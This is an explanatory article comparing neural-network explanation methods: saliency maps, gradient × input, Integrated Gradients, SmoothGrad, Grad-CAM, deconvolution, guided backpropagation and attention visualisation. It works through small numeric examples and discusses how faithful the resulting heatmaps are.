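# Saliency maps, deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention visualisation compared as explanation methods

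## What a heatmap of an input can be asked to show

Saliency maps, deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention visualisation are methods for explaining individual decisions of a neural network. Each method takes a trained network and one input, such as a photograph that the network has classified as a car, and assigns a number to every pixel or, for text, to every token (a word or a piece of a word). Plotting these numbers as colours over the input produces a heatmap. Readers naturally assume that the bright areas are the parts of the input that led to the decision.

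Researchers use the names for these methods inconsistently. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven, including "sensitivity map" and "feature attribution", and many papers call every heatmap a saliency map. Strictly, a saliency map displays the gradient of the network's output, a method Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, so "heatmap" is the safer word for the other kinds.

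A heatmap is usually meant to answer the question posed in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025): "Which parts of the input were most responsible for this prediction?" A pixel can be responsible because changing it would change the prediction, or because it supplied part of the evidence, and these can be different pixels. Understanding how they can differ requires a rough idea of how a network gets from pixels to a decision.

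### From pixels to a class score

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function σ to the sum. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write the value that unit i passes to unit j as zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the output, or activation, of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two. Unit j then outputs σ(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ), where bⱼ is its bias. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A unit that outputs zero for one input may output a positive value for another.

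In convolution, an image network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. Sliding the filter (−1, 1) along a row of pixels 0, 0, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, so the filter responds only to the edge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that convolution amounts to a matrix multiplication once the pixels are rearranged into columns, so a rule for weighted sums also applies to convolution. Many networks follow a convolution with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Max-pooling reduces 1, 7, 3, 2 to 7, and a method that works backwards through the layer needs the original position of the 7.

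Very deep networks also contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that y = F(x) + x in the notation of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Information can then pass both through F and around it at every block. According to *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), this lets signals travel directly between any two blocks, forwards and backwards.

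The network finally outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the scores are 2 for "car" and 1 for "bus", "car" has a probability of 0.73. If the score for "bus" drops to 0, the probability of "car" rises to 0.88, although its own score has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score rather than the probability when they generated images typical of a class, and heatmap methods commonly start from the raw score too.

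Training requires the derivative of the network's error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, starting at the output and multiplying by one local derivative after another. For a weighted sum, the local derivative is the weight. For a ReLU, it is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. For max-pooling, it is 1 at the position with the largest value and 0 at the others. A skip connection passes the derivative back unchanged and adds it to the one that comes back through F. If backpropagation starts from a class score instead of the error and continues to the pixels, it gives the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel. Deconvolution and LRP also work from output to input, but they change the rules for computing the backward signal, the quantity passed from layer to layer.

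Transformers, the architecture that according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) dominates among today's AI assistants, need one further component. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need*, around attention, which moves information between the positions of a sequence. An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head

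1. takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on,
2. divides the results by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors,
3. applies softmax, which yields attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and
4. averages the value vectors using these weights.

In matrix form, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. If the scaled products for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Filter weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new attention weights for every input, so a token affects both what a head passes on and how much of it. Models have many heads, and Vaswani and colleagues used eight in each of six encoder layers, so the encoder alone produces 48 tables of attention weights for one sentence.

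A skip connection adds the output of the heads to the vector already held at each position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this running total as a residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Attention heads and feed-forward layers keep adding to it. A final matrix converts the last vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the "class" being explained in a language model is usually the next token.

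### Four questions about one decision

A saliency map shows which pixels would change the score if they were altered slightly. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution to find what pattern in an image had excited a given unit in the middle of a network. They projected the unit's activity back into pixels, and the result looks like a fragment of the image. The projection can start from any unit, so the result need not concern a class.

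Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). It gives each pixel a positive or negative share of the class score, depending on whether the pixel counts for or against the class. The shares in each layer add up to the class score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains.

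Attention visualisation shows which positions the model read from when it updated a given position. It needs no backward pass because the model already computes the attention weights in the forward pass. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models easier to interpret, and found heads whose behaviour seemed related to sentence structure. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a decision, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

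People confuse the questions about change and about contribution more often than the others. Samek and colleagues separate them with the example of a car. Partial derivatives show what change would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image indicates that a car is present. Suppose a score is 5x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0, 3). The score is five times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so anyone who wants to change the decision should look at x₁. But x₁ is zero, so the whole score of 3 came from x₂. Several of the people who drew this distinction had also invented LRP, which it favours, but the distinction doesn't depend on LRP.

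Two heatmaps of the same decision can therefore differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is expected because the methods measure different quantities. But even a single question may not determine a single heatmap. Wang and colleagues observe that a heatmap has as many unknowns as the input has features, while the prediction supplies only one number to constrain them. For example, a score of 1 can be divided between two inputs as ½ and ½, or as 3 and −2. Every method uses some further assumption to choose a division, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

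### Faithfulness, plausibility and the object in the picture

Samek and colleagues warn that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and is not a segmentation mask (an outline of the object), although viewers tend to judge it by whether it highlights the object. In their example of a handwritten 3, a map that colours the whole digit evenly explains little because it does not show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8 or a 9. The missing stroke on the left helps distinguish them, so a good heatmap may well highlight blank paper. Context can matter as much. If something hides the wheels and handlebar of a bicycle, the cyclist may be the best evidence left.

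The network may also rely on something it should not. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlighted the snow would accurately show what the classifier used, even though it would look wrong to anyone who knows dogs.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that explains a text classifier's decisions by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights had nothing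 to do with the classifier's reasoning. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The same argument counts against asking people which heatmap looks best. Anyone who could tell whether a heatmap matches the model's computation would not need the heatmap, so their answers measure plausibility. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the most harmful kind. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who relies on such an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

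Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and somebody will always find an input on which it fails. Judging how faithful a heatmap is requires something to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is the change in the model's output when part of the input is removed.

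### Taking one input away

The leave-one-out effect of a feature is the class score minus the score after removing that feature. The effect is positive if the feature supported the class and negative if the score rises without it. *AISA* (2026), a paper on highway construction safety, applies the same subtraction to probabilities to find the words that sway a text classifier. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) uses negative effects, where erasing something improves the decision, to diagnose a network's errors. In a similar test on images, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but leaving the ball in view changed the most probable label to "tennis ball".

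The procedure is slow because an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 extra runs of the network, one per pixel, whereas a saliency map needs a single backward pass. The result also depends on how a pixel is removed. Setting it to zero may turn it black, and black may itself be evidence of something. Alternatives include an average value, a blurred patch and a value sampled from other images. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 published explanation methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Wang and colleagues note that a score may fall because evidence was lost or because the removal damaged the image.

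A token can influence the score even if removing it leaves the score unchanged, because another feature may carry the same evidence. If the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score to 0. This case is an exception to Ferrando and colleagues' inference that a token had no influence if the score stays the same without it. A removal test deletes several features one after another, in the order a heatmap ranks them, and records how fast the class score falls, as Samek and colleagues did with image regions.

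A network with two inputs and three ReLU units is enough to show how awkward leave-one-out effects can be. It has no biases, and its units compute

- a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- a₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

and its class score is 4a₁ + 3a₂ − a₃. For the input x = (2, 1) the activations are 1, 0 and 3, which gives a score of 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. Removing an input here means setting it to zero.

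| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Score | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), intact | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | – |
| (0, 1), x₁ removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| (2, 0), x₂ removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| (0, 0), both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The leave-one-out effect of x₁ is −1, and it is negative because of the initially inactive unit a₂. Removing x₁ reduces a₁ from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 4, and reduces a₃ from 3 to 1, which raises the score by 2. These changes alone would bring the score to −1 and give x₁ an effect of +2, which is evidence in favour of the class. But removing x₁ also activates a₂, which adds 3 and brings the score to 2. The effect of x₂ is −5 because removing it doubles a₁ and reduces a₃, and both changes raise the score.

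Removing either input alone raises the score, so each appears to count against the class, yet together they lift the score from 0 to 1. The direction of each input's effect also depends on whether the other is present. Adding x₁ to an empty input raises the score by 6, while adding it when x₂ is already present lowers the score by 1. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without endorsing it, an assumption behind heatmaps that different parts of the input contribute independently. This network violates that assumption with only two inputs, and no pair of numbers, one for each input, can record everything in the table.

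The size of the change matters too. Unit a₂ outputs zero until x₁ falls below 1, the value of x₂. Setting x₁ to zero crosses that threshold, but a slight change to x₁ does not, so a₂ contributes nothing to the derivative of the score at (2, 1).

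## Saliency maps and the sensitivity of the class score

A saliency map starts from the gradient, the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to each input. Near (2, 1), where a₂ is inactive, the score of the three-unit network is 4(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂), or 3x₁ − 5x₂, so the gradient is (3, −5). Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.5.

### From the gradient to a map

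Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. To turn the derivatives into a heatmap, they

1. choose a class, usually the one with the highest score, and take its logit,
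2. backpropagate from that logit to the pixels,
3. take the absolute value of every derivative, and
4. keep the largest of the three values (red, green and blue) at each pixel.

On the small network, step 3 turns (3, −5) into the saliency map (3, 5). Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a pixel that would raise the class score by getting brighter looks the same as one that would raise it by getting darker. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that whether this matters depends on the data. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball gives positive derivatives if it is white on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a bright background. The researchers found absolute values clearer for photographs. Step 4 also discards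 the colour. Red, green and blue derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9, which doesn't show that the value came from green.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects. They gave a segmentation program the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then drew a box around the result. Their method had a top-5 error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest. The winner's error was 29.9%, but its training included the localisation task and theirs did not. The result indicates that large derivatives tend to cluster on the object, but the error rate doesn't measure the map alone, because the program used colour to fill in the parts that the map had missed.

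### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, which gives (3 × 2, −5 × 1) = (6, −5) on the small network. The saliency map ranks x₂ above x₁ because it measures sensitivity, while gradient × input, which estimates contribution, gives x₁ the larger number. In a linear model without a bias, the products are the terms that add up to the score. They also add up to the small network's score of 1, because it has no biases. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the basic form of LRP gives the same numbers for ReLU networks of this kind.

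Gradient × input assumes that the slope at the input stays constant as a feature moves to zero. This is accurate for x₂, because no unit switches on or off as x₂ falls from 1 to 0, and the leave-one-out effect is also −5. For x₁, gradient × input predicts an effect of 6, but the true effect is −1 because a₂ becomes active as x₁ moves to zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input image also makes heatmaps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always receives a score of 0, so if black is encoded as 0, the heatmap will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model classifies the image correctly.

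### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be zero even when the input matters a great deal to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, staying flat for all larger x. At x = 2 the score is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the saliency map and gradient × input both assign zero to the function's only input.

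Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The derivative is 1 on the half of the line below x = 1 and 0 on the other half, so its average is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score.

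Exact attributions from Integrated Gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough of them. In the example, five equal steps, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, give 2 × ⅖ = 0.8 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of F(x) − F(x′).

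On the small network, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (6, −5) again. Every point on the line is a multiple of (2, 1), and the same units stay active throughout, so the gradient is constant. Integrated Gradients can correct gradient × input only where units switch along the line. It does not evaluate inputs off that line, such as (0, 1), where removing x₁ had activated a₂.

The attributions depend on the choice of a straight line from baseline to input. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller all along the line and receives the entire score of 1. If the inputs instead move from baseline to actual value one at a time, whichever moves last gets the credit, and averaging over both orders gives ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective, but argue that the straight line is the only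 path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that the method is unique under four other sets of axioms, so the case for it depends on which axioms one accepts.

Integrated Gradients has helped researchers find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, they found that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to an error in how the architecture combined its features.

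### The baseline and the meaning of zero

The attribution in the saturation example depends on the baseline. x receives 2 with a baseline of −1, where f is −1, and 0 with a baseline of 1, where f is already 1. Both values are correct relative to their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The second condition is needed because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant" and still contain a lot of structure that would affect the heatmap. With a black image as the baseline, however, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball receives no attribution.

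Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some heatmaps depend on the zero point of the data. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a copy for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The copy has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift, so both networks give the same output and gradient for every digit. The saliency maps matched, but the heatmaps from gradient × input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros differed between the two networks.

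The small network behaves the same way. If we subtract 2 from both inputs, so that (2, 1) becomes (0, −1), and add 4 to the bias of a₃ to compensate, the score remains 1 and the gradient remains (3, −5). But gradient × input changes from (6, −5) to (0, 5). The first input's contribution falls to zero and the second's changes sign, although we only moved the zero point of the input scale.

Kindermans and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, but for Integrated Gradients it is at least as much a failure to move the baseline. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so the two heatmaps use different blank images as the baseline. The heatmaps agreed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings. Even with this baseline, a checkerboard-shaped shift made them disagree, and the checkerboard appeared in the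 heatmap. By the formula, adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would restore agreement, but this requires knowing about the shift.

### Why the maps are noisy

Saliency maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. One cause is that a ReLU's derivative jumps between 0 and 1 when the unit switches on or off. In the small network at (1.01, 1), the gradient is (3, −5) and the score is −1.97. At (0.99, 1), a₁ has switched off and a₂ has switched on, so the gradient is (−4, 2), and the score is −1.96. The score has changed by only 0.01, but both derivatives have changed sign.

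Deep networks contain far more such switches. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient of networks with one input and 200 ReLU units per layer at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring points have similar values, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

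The proposed explanation is based on counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decline to roughly 1/√L if the network also rescales its layers suitably, and the predicted correlation for one such network with 100 layers is 0.7.

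These results don't fully explain noisy saliency maps. The analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect that shattering "should decrease during training". It also compares gradients at different inputs, while the noise in a saliency map is variation between the pixels of one image. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trained image classifier. They tracked the derivatives at one pixel as they added noise too faint for a person to see. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version of the image correctly.

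### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. Using 50 samples requires 50 backward passes instead of one.

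Averaging removes fluctuations that cancel over a small neighbourhood. At the input (1, 1) in the small network, about half the noisy copies fall on each side of the switch, so the average is roughly (−0.5, −1.5). This is a fair summary of the slope across the neighbourhood, but it isn't the gradient on either side. Averaging doesn't fix saturation or sensitivity to the zero point. With x = 2 in the earlier example and σ = 0.2, a noisy copy would have to land five standard deviations away to reach the sloping part of the function, so SmoothGrad still returns practically zero. Kindermans and colleagues found that smoothed gradient × input still changed when they shifted the data.

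The noise can also cause a problem by pushing pixel values in some copies outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise to these out-of-range values.

The evidence for SmoothGrad was mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, so they assessed how plausible the maps looked. They acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide real information about it. Display choices also affect how a map looks. A few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the map may turn almost black unless the program caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

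### Gradients at the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM avoids much of the pixel noise by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, as *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of activations, Aᵏ. The method averages the derivative of the class score over all positions in the grid to get one weight per filter, αₖ, and then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ) at each position. If two filters have weights 2 and −1, activations of 3 and 1 give 5, while activations of 1 and 4 give −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. The resulting heatmap is specific to a class but coarse, because the grid has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class. In user studies, Grad-CAM helped untrained people recognise the stronger of two networks. This shows that the heatmaps are useful, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful to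 the network.

### Adding the same function to every logit

All the calculations so far explain a single output, usually a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object that a logit has no fixed meaning on its own. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that number is a function of the input, g(x), the modified network still makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

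Suppose the small network's score is one of several logits. Adding 5x₂ to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the score's gradient from (3, −5) to (3, 0), so x₂ disappears from the saliency map.

This argument applies to more than gradients. Integrated Gradients and even the leave-one-out effect change in the same way if they are computed from a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise anyone running a removal test to record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. Sundararajan and colleagues defined Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1, and that version is unaffected.

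g also cancels in the gradient of the log-probability, which equals ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, the gradient of the chosen logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. With only "car" and "bus", at probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, it is 0.27 × (∇f_car − ∇f_bus), which shows what favours a car over a bus. The gradient of the "car" logit alone may highlight a pixel that raises both scores equally and so can't affect the decision, even in a network that nobody has tampered with.

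The gradient of a probability almost disappears when the network is very confident. At 99.9% certainty, the factor 0.27 shrinks to 0.001, so any noise can dominate the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the training loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and its derivative by as much as 10. Subtracting the average therefore resolves the objection about logits but doesn't make gradients stable.

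Logit gradients often resemble the object, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier unintentionally learns what images of each class look like. A logit can be treated as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class, in which case its gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that brought this implicit density closer to the real images or pushed it further away. They replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured accuracy. Maps from the networks with improved densities identified unimportant pixels best, and maps from the network with the worsened density did worst.

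Surprisingly, gradients from the improved networks identified the unimportant pixels of the standard network better than its own gradients did. This suggests that a good-looking gradient map may depend more on the data than on the particular model. Smoothness could also explain the result, because penalising large gradients worked about as well as the penalty designed to improve the density. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients or, failing that, to use them only on networks trained with such penalties. Taking the difference between two logits guards against the shift itself without retraining.

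### Transformers and language models

Gradient maps require only a differentiable model and access to its parameters, so they work for transformers as well as convolutional networks. Someone who can only query a model cannot compute them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, and the gradient methods ran on all eight. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, both designed for transformers, ran on only one of the seven transformer variants.

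The input to a language model is a list of vectors, one per token, so the gradient also has one vector per token. The length of a token's gradient vector measures sensitivity, and its dot product with the token's own vector is gradient × input. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models, compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for finding influential tokens, and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable. For models that take images and write text, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) reports that pixel gradients take little compute but are often noisy and poorly aligned with meaningful regions. Its formula uses the log-probability of the next token, so the objection about shifted logits doesn't apply.

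Vision transformers add a grid pattern to the noise. They cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiply each patch by the same matrix to make a token. The gradient passes back through that matrix separately for each patch, so the map can change abruptly at patch borders. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* found visible patches in a vision transformer's gradient-based maps, though these maps traced the influence of training images, not the class score.

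In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) trace some of the instability to attention. They write a transformer layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on the input. By the product rule, the derivative contains L(X) and a second term for how L changes with X. Suppose a layer multiplies an input x = 2 by a weight of 0.5, and this weight falls by 0.4 for each unit increase in x. The derivative is 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3, although the weight is positive. DAVE drops the second term, averages what remains over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies by the input. Wróbel and colleagues report that the resulting heatmaps are more stable and precise than those from existing methods. But changing a token does change the attention weights, so the dropped term is part of the model's true sensitivity, and DAVE's heatmaps no longer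 show what a small change to the image would do.

Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. Gradient methods performed worse on Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers when the test was whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object, but they did poorly on transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects, they found that much of the apparent advantage came from the leniency of the box test.

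## Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and image reconstruction

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from a saliency map only in how their backward pass treats ReLUs. This change replaces the saliency map's scattered dots with clean pictures that often show the object. The result is no longer a gradient, so it doesn't measure sensitivity, and researchers disagree about what it does measure.

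### Projecting a unit's activity back into pixels

The filters of an image network's first layer are easy to display as small pictures because their weights apply to pixels. The weights of later layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so they mean little on their own. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the trained network in reverse and needs no training of its own. To examine one unit, Zeiler and Fergus

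1. run the network on an image and record the position of the largest value in every max-pooling region (they call these records switches),
2. set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero,
3. place the backward signal at the recorded positions wherever it meets a max-pooling layer,
4. set the negative values in the signal to zero,
5. apply the transposed filters, which means flipping each filter horizontally and vertically, and
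6. repeat steps 3 to 5, layer by layer, until the signal reaches the pixels.

If pooling reduced 1, 7, 3, 2 to 7, the switch holds the second position, and a returning signal of 7 becomes 0, 7, 0, 0. The other three values are lost. The transposed filters don't undo the convolution either. The filter (−1, 1) turned the row 0, 0, 5, 5 into 0, 5, 0, and its transpose turns 0, 5, 0 into 0, −5, 5, 0. This marks the edge but no longer shows that everything to the right of it was bright. So deconvolution, despite its name, doesn't invert the network. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) likewise separates methods that display activation patterns from methods that estimate the values an earlier layer held.

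Zeiler and Fergus applied the procedure to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each filter, they found the nine strongest activations and projected each one separately. Second-layer filters responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer filters to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects in varying poses. The projections showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to grass in the background, although the nine image patches that excited it seemed to have little in common.

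Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to improve the design of the network that had set the ImageNet record in 2012. They saw artefacts in the second layer and traced them to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, and classification improved.

To check the projections, they slid their grey square over the image and recorded a single filter's activity. It dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, so the projection had correctly located what activated the filter. But the same experiment showed that the most active filter need not determine the class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest filter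 responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog.

### Three rules for a ReLU

The backward pass can also start from a class score, which makes the result comparable with a saliency map. Samek and colleagues explain that the two methods treat pooling and filters identically and differ only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution ignores the forward pass and blocks negative signals. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two masks in *Striving for Simplicity* and named the result guided backpropagation.

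In the small network with the score 4a₁ + 3a₂ − a₃, the signals that arrive at the three units are 4, 3 and −1. At the input (2, 1), a₁ and a₃ are active and a₂ is not.

| Method | A ReLU passes the signal if | Signals left at a₁, a₂, a₃ | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active | 4, 0, −1 | (3, −5) |
| Deconvolution | the signal is positive | 4, 3, 0 | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold | 4, 0, 0 | (4, −4) |

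The heatmap is the sum of each remaining signal multiplied by its unit's weights. For deconvolution, this is 4 × (1, −1) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (1, −1). Deconvolution lets a signal of 3 through the second unit, although that unit was inactive and contributed nothing to the score. It also blocks the signal from a₃, the only unit that lowered the class score. Only guided backpropagation adds a backward mask to the usual forward one, although Sarpong and Commey describe both methods this way.

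Springenberg and colleagues justify the backward mask by saying that they want to see only what raises the activation of the unit they are visualising, and a negative signal belongs to a neuron that lowers it. The result, (4, −4), is neither the slope, which is (3, −5), nor a breakdown of the score, which are the two things people usually want to know about a decision. Multiplying it by the input gives (8, −4), which adds up to 4, the contribution of a₁ alone, while the score is 1.

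### Deconvolution without pooling

Deconvolution ignores which units were active, so the image can affect the heatmap almost only through the switches. The small network has no pooling and so no switches. If each backward pass starts with a signal of 1, changing the input from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the gradient to (−4, 2) and the guided map to (−3, 3), because a₁ becomes inactive and a₂ becomes active. The deconvolution map remains (1, −1), as it would for any other input.

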